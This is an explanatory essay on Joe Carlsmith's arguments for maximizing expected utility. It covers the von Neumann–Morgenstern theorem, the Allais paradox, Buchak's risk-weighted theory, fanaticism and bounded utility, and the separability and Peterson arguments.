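# Joe Carlsmith's "On expected utility": the arguments for maximizing expected utility

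## Expected utility and the question the essays ask

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the chooser cannot be sure what will follow. Under the theory, a rational agent gives each possible outcome of an action a probability, gives it a number for how good or how preferred it is (its utility), multiplies the two, and adds up the products. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* the sum appears as

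EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. Expected utility maximization means choosing the action for which this sum is highest. According to a companion entry on the theory's rivals, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the part of rationality that concerns fitting means to ends. It also faces four standing challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

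In March 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published four essays on why anyone should choose this way. The first appeared on 16 March, the second on 18 March, and the collected text is dated 24 March. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. When he wrote the essays he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which he had joined full-time at the start of 2019, as he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

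Carlsmith's interest in expected utility was partly personal. He thought it could be worth spending a career trying to prevent an unlikely catastrophe, though he knew that such a career would probably make no difference. Before letting the theory guide a decision like that, he wanted to understand for himself why the reasoning behind it was supposed to be convincing. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) complains that defenders of the theory kept pointing him to mathematical theorems without explaining how the proofs work. He also worried about people who follow the theory only to avoid being called irrational on the basis of mathematics they have never understood.

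The first essay sets out the theory and rejects the most familiar argument for it. The second defends gambles that will probably fail. The third works through three arguments that take probabilities for granted, beginning with the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fourth covers arguments for having probabilities at all. Carlsmith says he worked from short, finite versions of the proofs and that one of them stayed "a bit of a black box" to him. He does not try to settle how strongly the theorems support maximizing expected utility, though he finds them "pretty compelling" taken together. He also sets aside disputes over tiny chances of enormous payoffs and over what the theorems imply about advanced AI.

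### One life for certain, or a small chance of a thousand

Most of the argument uses one example, a choice between two options. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, so that saving 1,000 is 1,000 times as good as saving one, then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and someone who maximizes expected utility picks B.

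Carlsmith pictures each action as a city on a square plot. Each possible outcome is a skyscraper whose base area represents its probability and whose height represents its utility, so the total volume of the buildings is the action's expected utility. A is one low building that covers the whole plot, while B is a single tower in the corner with ten times the volume.

The case for B depends on the premise about equal lives as well as on the theory. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving one person has a utility of 1, B beats A only when saving 1,000 people has a utility above 100. Someone who put it at 60 would maximize expected utility by choosing A. In a note to *Expected Utility Maximization*, a 2024 adaptation of the first two essays, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that claims about how the value of lives adds up go beyond the formal theory. To argue for B, Carlsmith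 therefore has to defend both an ethical view and a theory of choice.

B bothers people because it "predictably loses", as Carlsmith puts it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the person who picks it saves nobody when they could have saved somebody.

### The long run

The usual answer is that B does better if the choice comes up often enough. By the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent trials is very likely to be close to the expected value. Over 500 independent rounds, B has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success saves twice as many people as 500 rounds of A. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the argument also applies to a series of different decisions, as long as they are probabilistically independent and their probabilities and utilities are not too extreme.

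Carlsmith thinks the long-run argument is not good enough, and he seems right. Defenders of the theory still want to recommend B to someone who will only ever make this one choice, but the argument gives them no reason to. It is nearly as weak for career choices, because people can change careers only a few times, and even over ten rounds B has about a 90% chance of failing every time.

Failures can also be correlated. For example, B might save people only if seven particular digits of pi, which nobody has looked up, are all odd, a chance of about 0.8%. The digits do not change between rounds, so if they are not all odd, someone who chooses B every round will never save anyone. The 2024 version has a more realistic case, in which a charity can give 1,000 patients an old drug that has a 1% chance of working on a new strain of their disease. The drug will work for all of them or for none, and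 handing out more of it does not raise that chance.

The repetition can sometimes come from other people with the same values taking similar gambles. But if there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and all the maximizers join the effort to deflect it, there is a 95% chance that all their work is unnecessary. Some people also have no one who shares their values. Carlsmith's example is Bob, whose only aim is that Bob should eat as many corn fritters as possible.

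The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further objections. First, the argument assumes that a win in one round is worth the same whatever happened in the others, which is false of money, since a tenth million adds less to a life than the first. Second, the law of large numbers makes a good average highly probable but doesn't guarantee it, so the argument already relies on some view about how to act on probabilities, which is what it was supposed to defend.

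### Drowning swimmers and numbered balls

Carlsmith answers the worry about losing by saying that the prize is sometimes worth the risk. He offers three arguments to make this vivid for A and B. One breaks a long shot into a chain of coin flips and belongs with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The other two need no formal theory.

Suppose 1,000 people are drowning. Option A rescues one of them, picked at random, and option B has a 1% chance of rescuing them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under A and a 1% chance under B, so all 1,000 want the rescuer to choose B. Carlsmith asks in what sense a rescuer who picks A is helping them. He suspects such a rescuer mostly wants to be someone who saved a life.

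The other argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. B saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 comes out. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, on ball 2 instead seems no worse, because the balls are equally likely. By the same reasoning, we can move Sally to ball 3, John to ball 4, and so on until each ball has ten people assigned to it. Now ten people survive whichever ball comes out. If no step made things better or worse, B is exactly as good as saving ten people for certain, which is plainly better than saving one.

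The first step raises the chance that somebody survives from 1% to 2%, and by the end the chance is 100%. A cautious person who cares about avoiding total failure, and not only about each person's odds, will regard these steps as improvements. They can agree that saving ten lives for certain is better than saving one for certain and still prefer A to B, because they think the ten certain lives are better than B too. The urn argument works only for people who judge the outcome on each ball separately from the outcomes on the others. Carlsmith himself calls counting lives and drawing balls "easy mode" for the theory, because the value of saving one person plausibly does not depend on who else survives.

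The drowning argument has a weak point too: it assumes that the person saved under A is chosen at random. If everyone knows that A would save Sally, the 1,000 people no longer all want B. Choosing B over A would lower Sally's chance of surviving from 100% to 1% and raise each of the other 999 people's chances from 0% to 1%. Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of identified versus statistical lives, and some think the difference matters.

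Carlsmith doubts that learning the name would make it right to switch from B to A. If it did, all 1,000 swimmers ought to pay heavily beforehand to keep the rescuer from finding out, and the rescuer might have reason to pay too, to stay free to do what everybody wants, which does look odd. He adds that, whatever its merits, the objection has nothing to do with predictably losing.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian give a fuller reply in the adaptation. They argue that giving 1,000 people an equal chance of being the one survivor cannot be morally worse than giving the whole chance to one arbitrary person. B is better than the equal lottery, so it is also better than saving the known person. The reasoning is valid, and a critic has to attack the first premise, most likely by denying that Sally's claim is arbitrary once the rescuer knows that help will reach her. But the reply cannot restore unanimity.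 Sally loses 99 points, so the case for B now depends on adding up 999 small gains to different people, which the original argument never had to do.

### The garden and the deer

Unlike lives and numbered balls, most choices don't come with ready-made units. Carlsmith imagines someone who has grown a beautiful garden and is looking forward to an afternoon walk, but hears talk in the village pub that a family of deer is passing through and trampling gardens. Staying home would protect the garden from the deer.

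| | Deer come | Deer do not come |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | walk, no garden | walk and garden |
| Stay | garden, no walk | garden, no walk |

Suppose the gardener would give up ten walks to save the garden. Let the best outcome (walk and garden) have a utility of 1 and the worst (walk, no garden) a utility of 0. Missing one walk lowers the utility by 0.1, so staying in with the garden intact has a utility of 0.9. If p is the probability that the deer come, walking has an expected utility of 1 − p and staying has 0.9, so walking is better exactly when p is below 10%.

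The gardener may protest that nobody can put a probability on deer. Carlsmith answers that they still have to go out or stay in. If they go out and want their choices to fit the theory, they must be treating the probability as below 10%. Similarly, someone who is sure that the chance of deer is 1%, but says that walks and gardens are too different to compare, reveals by going out that they value one walk more than a hundredth of the garden.

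If we know neither the gardener's probability that deer will come nor how much the garden is worth to them, a single choice doesn't determine both. Staying in is consistent with a 1% chance of deer and a garden worth 150 walks, but also with a 10% chance and a garden worth 15. Further choices narrow down the possibilities. For example, the gardener could choose between winning a million dollars if the deer come and winning it if a particular ball is drawn from an urn of 20, which has a 5% chance. They should bet on the ball if they think the chance of deer is 1%, and on the deer if they think it is 10%.

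Carlsmith makes this claim about people who accept the theory. He grants that if a person's choices don't fit any set of probabilities and utilities, it is harder to say which ones to attribute to them. Even a committed maximizer can't use the theory to determine what a garden is worth, or which of two conflicting judgments to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field similarly, as a minimal account of rationality that concerns how attitudes cohere and sets aside which desires are appropriate. In Carlsmith's words, "you just have to decide"; the theorems don't settle whether to fund bed nets against malaria or work on existential risk.

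### From preferences to numbers, and a money pump

The garden case derived numbers from choices, and the theorems in the later essays do this in general, using a few basic terms. A preference is a ranking of one option above another; an agent who ranks neither higher may be indifferent between them. A lottery is an option with one or more possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A and B are both lotteries, though A has only one possible outcome. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers them.

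Utilities have to reflect how strongly someone prefers each outcome, because a ranking alone is not enough to determine the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The ratio between the gaps in utility has to stay fixed. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, preserves that ratio and never changes which action has the higher expected utility.

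A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain rules can be described as maximizing expected utility. The conclusion that rational people maximize expected utility requires two more premises. The first is that rationality requires obeying those rules, and the second is that a person who can be described by a set of probabilities and utilities really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as controversial. Critics of the second point out that the same person also fits other descriptions, including some in which they have incoherent beliefs and do not maximize expected utility. Carlsmith assumes less than the second premise, since his ideal agent only has to act like a maximizer. He treats what a physical system actually prefers as a separate and harder question.

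Coherence arguments are meant to support the first premise by showing that an agent that breaks a rule of consistent choice or belief can be led to give up something it values and get nothing in return. The best-known kind is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

Someone who prefers an orange to an apple, a pear to an orange, and an apple to a pear, each by more than a dollar, would pay a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They would end up with an apple again and three dollars less. No utility function fits these preferences, because the orange's utility would have to be higher than the apple's, the pear's higher than the orange's, and the apple's higher than the pear's.

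This simple version of the argument has a flaw, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. A trader who knows all three offers in advance can see that they would trade the pear for an apple at the last one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with an apple and three dollars less, and they would rather keep the orange. So they buy the orange for a dollar and stop. They haven't been money-pumped, because they end up with a fruit they prefer to the one they started with.

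A trader who looks ahead can still lose money through a different series of offers. They again start with an apple. First, they can pay a dollar to end the game and keep it. If they decline, they can swap the apple for a pear for free, which also ends the game. If they decline again, they can either swap the apple for an orange for free or keep it. Working backwards, they would take the orange at the last step. They prefer a pear to an orange, so they would take the pear at the middle step. The first choice is therefore between a pear and an apple minus a dollar. They prefer the apple by more than a dollar, so they pay, even though they could have kept the apple for free by declining every offer. The problem, more than the lost dollar, is that the trader's own preferences led them, with full knowledge of what was coming, to a result they consider worse than one that was available throughout.

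## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, long shots and fanaticism

The best-known representation theorem concerns choices between lotteries with known odds. To explain it, Carlsmith imagines someone helping God decide which world to create. God has a finite menu of worlds and a spinner that can produce any odds, and he offers the chooser pairs of lotteries over the worlds. The chooser can study each world for as long as they like. Neither God nor the chooser is part of any world on the menu, and once the choice is made, neither will ever have existed.

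In this strange setting, the act of choosing is not part of what is chosen. Suppose a man prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly, and Rome to mountaineering, because Rome is cultured. He also prefers staying home to Rome, because he would rather watch television. His preferences seem to go in a circle, but staying home after turning down the mountains is a different world from staying home after turning down Rome, and he can rank the two differently. This would not excuse a circular ranking of whole worlds.

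### The four axioms

The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, if the chooser refuses to compare them, God throws both to his dog, Fido, and picks the one Fido drools on more. An indifferent chooser can happily leave the choice to Fido, but Carlsmith thinks that someone who leaves it to Fido because the lotteries "can't be compared" is giving up a decision they could have made themselves. He doesn't expect this argument to convince people who defend incomplete preferences.

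Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Besides the money pump, Carlsmith points out that if someone with circular preferences is offered all three options at once, whichever one they choose, they pass up another they prefer to it. He also wonders what such a person is trying to do, since following their preferences from one option to the next would bring the world back to where it started.

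The proof relies mostly on the independence axiom. By this axiom, someone who prefers a world of puppies to a world of mud should also prefer a coin flip between flowers and puppies to a coin flip between flowers and mud, whatever they think of flowers. Suppose that heads brings flowers and tails brings a choice between puppies and mud. It would be odd to ask for mud before the flip and then want puppies when the coin lands tails. Someone who did would pay before the flip to swap puppies on tails for mud on tails, and half the time, when the coin landed tails, would pay again to swap back.

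The last axiom, continuity, applies when someone prefers A to B and B to C. A high enough chance of A, with C otherwise, must be better than B, and a low enough chance must be worse. Carlsmith thinks this holds even when C is death, though it can seem wrong there. He thinks people would accept a small enough risk of dying to eat at a good restaurant instead of a mediocre one, because the risk can be made far smaller than that of walking a few blocks to the good one. He admits that the money pump for this axiom is weaker than those for the other axioms. Someone who refuses every gamble that includes torture can reply that torture is that bad, although they may then have to pay any finite price to avoid the tiniest risk of it.

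According to the theorem, a chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u gives higher numbers to the lotteries they prefer and also satisfies

u(ApB) = p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B)

where ApB is a lottery with a chance p of A and otherwise B. In other words, the chooser acts like someone who maximizes expected utility.

### Building the utility function

Suppose the chooser ranks puppies first, then frogs, flowers and mud. We give puppies a utility of 1 and mud a utility of 0. The utility of frogs is the chance of puppies, with mud otherwise, that the chooser finds exactly as good as frogs for certain. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If an 80% chance matches frogs and a 10% chance matches flowers, their utilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

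These numbers rank lotteries correctly only if the chooser always prefers a higher chance of the best world. For example, one lottery might give a 90% chance of puppies and another a 50% chance, with mud otherwise. We can line up the spinner so that both lotteries give puppies on the same half of the wheel and mud on the same tenth. They differ only on the remaining 40%, where the first gives puppies and the second gives mud. Since the chooser prefers puppies to mud, the first lottery is better by independence.

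Now take a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers. The chooser is indifferent between frogs and an 80% chance of puppies, and between flowers and a 10% chance of puppies, so independence allows us to substitute those lotteries for the frogs and the flowers. The total chance of puppies is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

and the chance of mud is 0.69. The mixture is exactly as good as a 31% chance of puppies, so its utility is 0.31, which is also its expected utility.

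The 0.8 assigned to the world of frogs reflects which gambles the chooser would accept, not how much good that world contains. A person who is very cautious with lives can satisfy all four axioms with a utility function that rises slowly as more people are saved. So to defend option B, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, over saving one for certain, Carlsmith needs some premise about which gambles with lives are worth taking.

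### Seven coin flips

Carlsmith constructs a long shot from gambles that bother people less. Many people would choose a coin flip that saves five lives on heads over saving one life for certain. They would also choose a flip that saves 15 on heads over saving five for certain. Independence lets us replace the five lives in the first gamble with the second flip. The result is a 25% chance of saving 15 people, and anyone who accepted both flips should prefer it to saving one person for certain, even though it fails three times in four.

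To extend the chain, suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and saving twice as many if a coin lands heads. After seven flips, saving one person for certain is as good as a 0.78% chance of saving 128. B offers a higher chance of saving more people than that gamble does, so B is better than saving one person for certain.

As Carlsmith notes, the argument can still work if the person wants more than double the lives for each flip. If they want 2.68 times as many, seven flips lead to just under 1,000 lives, and the argument holds. If they want three times as many, seven flips lead to 2,187, which is more than B offers.

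### The case against independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample in 1953. In it, people make two separate choices about a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice: 11% chance | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
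| Second choice: 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the safe million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. But within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and on the other 11 tickets the two choices are identical. If $0 has a utility of 0, taking the safe million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and taking the 10% chance of $5 million implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both preferences.

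The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people with these preferences can be perfectly rational. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* defends a theory that considers utilities, probabilities and the person's attitude to risk, which determines how much weight they give to worse outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first.

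To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, we add the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak gives the example of Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². She values a coin flip between 100 and 0 at 25, while an expected utility maximizer would value it at 50.

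Suppose Rhoda's utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The safe million is worth 1 to her, and the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes the million. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses the chance of $5 million and has the Allais preferences.

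Rhoda would also reject B. Even if she values every life equally, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth only 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 to her, against 1 for saving one person. She wants four times as many lives for each coin flip, so her chain of seven flips leads to 16,384 lives. An expected utility maximizer who prefers A must value 1,000 lives at less than 100 times one life, but Rhoda can prefer A without doing so.

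Carlsmith knows people often violate independence, but this doesn't worry him much. He thinks fear, nervousness and regret belong in the description of the prizes. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million feels worse than getting nothing from a long shot. If we count "nothing, plus regret" as a separate outcome, the two Allais choices no longer match on ticket 100, so the person hasn't violated independence.

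That works for people who would feel the regret. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out that someone could care only about money and still have the Allais preferences. Carlsmith's thought experiment makes the problem worse, because a chooser who won't exist afterwards can't regret anything. Buchak objects more generally that we can make almost any preferences fit the theory if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, but that some reasonable preferences won't fit if we can't.

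Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, found a way to redescribe outcomes that avoids both problems. Buchak concedes this but argues that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognizable. In one example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks last.

A defender of independence can still appeal to the argument about changing one's mind after the coin flip. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* tests this argument on Frieda, who has the Allais preferences but learns whether her ticket is between 90 and 100 before she has to choose. If it is, in both problems she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she takes the $1 million both times, her choice in the second problem goes against what she wanted at the start, and she would have paid to commit herself in advance.

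Whether this makes her irrational depends on what she ultimately cares about. If she cares about the gambles themselves, her choice serves the aims she has when she makes it. If she only cares about where she ends up, she can stick to her original plan without paying anyone to hold her to it. This seems a good reply. Satisfying independence is still one way to avoid Frieda's loss, but someone who can keep to a plan can avoid that loss without satisfying independence.

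### Fifty coin flips

Carlsmith's chain can continue past seven flips. After 50, a chance of about one in 1.1 quadrillion to save 1.1 quadrillion people is as good as saving one person for certain. If each flip offers to save slightly more than double the number of people, the long shot is better.

The chain can also start from something much better than saving one life. Suppose that for every outcome, however good, there is another so much better that a coin flip for it beats getting the first for certain. Then for any certain good and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It follows from maximizing expected utility with an unbounded utility function (one with no ceiling), so every good argument for maximizing expected utility raises the same worry.

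Carlsmith calls this "a red flag", though he thinks we should still judge the arguments on their merits. He is confident that a 1% probability is large enough to act on, but he doesn't know how to tell which probabilities are too small. The essays offer no solution. His best guess is "something about bounded utility functions", but he hasn't worked out the details and doesn't expect to like the result.

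The version of the theorem Carlsmith proves doesn't lead to fanaticism, because a finite list of worlds always has a best one, and its utility is 1. (Martin Peterson's argument, which Carlsmith discusses later, needs unbounded utility.) But the bound in Carlsmith's version comes from the list being finite, and it could be extremely high. If the best world on the list is one where a quadrillion people are saved, the chooser may still give up saving one life for certain to get about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of that world.

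### What a ceiling costs

To avoid long shots like that, utility has to level off much sooner. For example, suppose the utility of saving n lives is

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Saving one person has a utility of about 0.000001. B has an expected utility of about 0.00001, so it is still nearly ten times as good as A. But a gamble with probability p can never have an expected utility as high as p, however many people it might save. Below odds of about one in a million, saving one person for certain is better than any long shot.

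The same function has much less attractive consequences when the numbers are large. Saving a million people has a utility of 0.5, so saving them for certain is better than a 50% chance of saving any number. Saving a billion for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of saving any number.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this problem is hard to escape. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the man's chance of living for 10^50,000 years is less than one in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

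A theory is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, if it implies that every trade is worth making and so is the whole series. It is timid if it implies that some trade isn't worth making, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only other possibility is that each trade is worth making but the whole series isn't, which violates transitivity. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory, and Beckstead and Thomas show that Buchak's theory is reckless too unless utility is bounded. Rhoda, for example, would give up a certain life for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance if it could save more than 10³⁰ people.

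Timidity looks worse in another of their examples, a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose we change it so that a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This is surely an improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the number usually saved by ten and reducing the number saved in the bad case by one. After 1,000 steps, a win usually saves 10^1,003 people but has a 1% chance of saving nobody. Anyone who thinks the original raffle was at least as good as this one has to reject one of the steps, even though each step usually saves ten times as many people and risks only one more life.

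Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a ceiling makes our choices depend on distant events we can't affect. Suppose the function above counts lives saved anywhere, and there is a 50% chance that a trillion people have been saved in a distant galaxy. One device will save a vast number of people here, but only if the distant trillion were saved. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people here, but only if the distant trillion weren't saved. The function favours the second device, because if the distant people were saved, the total is already so close to the ceiling that saving any number of others adds almost nothing.

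They find a floor on utility even harder to believe than a ceiling, because extra years of suffering don't seem to get less bad as they add up. Ignoring very small probabilities is also a problem, because a 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different outcomes, each extremely unlikely, and it would be absurd to ignore them all.

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept fanaticism. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that people who avoid it have to turn down attractive trade-offs and either treat choices with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that their rankings depend on remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and that they often fail to rank options the way they know they would if they learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson defends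 the argument about remote events against more recent objections.

A more modest response is that nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities reliably. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers a mugger who promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The victim thinks there is a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, so the offer is worth 100 days in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one. Allowing for mistakes in the estimate helps a little. In one of Russell's models, the victim should divide an estimate of one in a trillion by 225, which is enough to resist an offer whose expected value initially seemed to be 100 times the wallet's, but not 1,000 times. However large the correction, a mugger can promise more. Worse, a surprisingly low estimate is probably too low and should be raised, so the victim may refuse the muggers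 who seem most honest and pay the ones who seem least honest.

The defender of unbounded utility has a problem with consistency as well. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves it without assuming completeness, transitivity or even a utility function. Take someone who would always give up saving some number of people for a coin flip that saves three times as many, and would rather have a coin flip to save one person than save nobody. Consider this lottery:

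| Lives saved | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | and so on, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | and so on, halving |

Suppose we replace every prize with the coin flip this person prefers to it. Saving nobody becomes a flip for saving one life, saving one becomes a flip for three, saving three becomes a flip for nine, and so on. Since every prize has improved, the new lottery should be better. But the chance of saving one person is now half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on, while the chance of saving nobody is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 1/2. These are the same chances as in the original lottery, so this person has to prefer the lottery to itself.

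According to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, though it isn't clear that people can give up a preference just because it causes trouble. They could also deny that improving every prize always improves a lottery with infinitely many prizes. Several commenters prefer to exclude lotteries like this one, either by allowing only finitely many outcomes or by requiring enormous prizes to be sufficiently unlikely. That would block the proof, and Carlsmith's version of the theorem already has only finitely many worlds. But the post's author replies that our actual uncertainty about how many happy people there could be may have the same structure as the lottery.

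## Separability, Dutch books, Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof compares every outcome with a gamble between the best and worst worlds. Carlsmith describes two other arguments for maximizing expected utility that take probabilities as given but don't use this comparison. He then asks why anyone should have probabilities for things other than coins and spinners.

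### A common unit

Suppose God is deciding what to put on three planets. God's ranking is strongly separable if the ranking of options for any group of planets, including pairs, never depends on what is on the rest. For example, if puppies on planet 1 are better than mud when the other planets hold rocks and sand, they are also better when the others hold cats and ponies.

An example in the textbook chapter *Separability* shows why the pairs matter. At a rent of £500, someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40, but at £400 they prefer the beach flat. They may still always prefer more space and lower rent, other things equal. But no sum of separate scores for size, location and rent fits their preferences, because the rent would add the same amount to both flats' scores, so changing it couldn't reverse their order.

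In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, when at least three things matter, a sum of separate scores can represent complete and transitive preferences if and only if those preferences are strongly separable. Some infinite cases require a further technical condition.

Carlsmith explains the proof by finding a unit that we can trade between planets. We score any outcome on each planet as 0, then pick some improvement on planet 1 and call it one unit. One unit on planet 2 is whatever improvement would exactly make up for losing the one on planet 1, so that (1, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 0). A second unit there is whatever further improvement makes (0, 2, 0) as good as (1, 1, 0), and so on. We measure planet 3 in the same way. Separability guarantees that the exchange rate between planets 1 and 2 stays the same whatever happens on planet 3.

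Now we can compare (1, 5, 9) with (3, 4, 2). Moving one unit from planet 2 to planet 3 gives (1, 4, 10), and moving eight units from planet 3 to planet 1 gives (9, 4, 2). Neither move makes things better or worse, so (1, 5, 9) is as good as (9, 4, 2). That differs from (3, 4, 2) only on planet 1, where 9 is better than 3, so (1, 5, 9) is better than (3, 4, 2). The same method shows that the option with the larger total is better in any pair. It needs a rich supply of outcomes, since there may be nothing between mud and puppies that exactly makes up for a loss elsewhere.

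To get expected utility, we replace the planets with equally likely states. A 20% chance of flowers and an 80% chance of frogs becomes ten states with a 10% chance each, two with flowers and eight with frogs. If the chooser's preferences are strongly separable across states, the value of the lottery is the sum of ten scores, one for each state. It shouldn't matter which of the equally likely states gets which prize (we used the same step to move lives between numbered balls), so the same function u can score the prizes in every state. The total is 2u(flowers) + 8u(frogs), and dividing by ten gives the expected utility, 0.2u(flowers) + 0.8u(frogs).

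Swapping prizes between states doesn't always make sense. Someone who has just eaten a sandwich with a 50% chance of being poisoned would much rather win $10 million if the sandwich was safe than if it was deadly. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making the prizes entire worlds, so that being rich and alive is a different prize from being rich and dead.

The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects independence, because separability across states is much the same idea. *Separability* compares an option that gives a utility of 10 whichever way a coin lands with one that gives −10 or 30. The expected utilities are equal, and someone with separable preferences cannot prefer the first for being more even. Rhoda, the cautious chooser in Buchak's theory, values the second at −10 + 0.25 × 40 = 0, so she prefers the first.

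The argument adds generality, because the same proof applies to people or to moments in a life. This helps explain why sums turn up so often in ethics. But separability can be doubtful there too. For example, someone who likes wine occasionally but not every day cares less about wine today if they had some yesterday. *Separability* suggests that such a person has another basic desire, about the pattern, which the list of days leaves out. This preserves the formula by changing the description of what the person wants, as with regret in the Allais case.

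### Levelling the outcomes

The philosopher Martin Peterson wants an argument in which probabilities and utilities come first and tell people what to choose, rather than numbers that merely describe choices people have already made. His argument has four premises:

1. An act that is certain to give a utility of u is worth u.
2. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and the states are equally likely under both, it is the better act.
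3. We can redescribe any decision as one with equally likely states.
4. For any small loss t in one of two equally likely outcomes, there is some gain b in the other that always makes up for it.

These premises imply that b and t are equal. Suppose it took a gain of 3 on tails to offset a loss of 1 on heads. Then it would also take a gain of 3 on heads to offset a loss of 1 on tails. Making both changes would improve both outcomes by 2 but leave the lottery exactly as good as before, which contradicts the second premise.

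So we can move utility from one state to another, a unit at a time. Suppose puppies have a utility of 9 and frogs have a utility of 4, and a lottery gives puppies with 20% probability and frogs otherwise.

| State (20% each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one move | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After two moves | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After three moves | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
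| After four moves | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last lottery is certain to give 5, so the first is worth 5 too, which is its expected utility.

Carlsmith finds this argument weaker than the separability argument because its fourth premise rules out bounded utility. If tails already gives the highest possible utility, no improvement to tails can make up for a loss on heads. Restricting the premise to trades that stay below that maximum may be enough to fix this, since levelling only moves outcomes towards each other.

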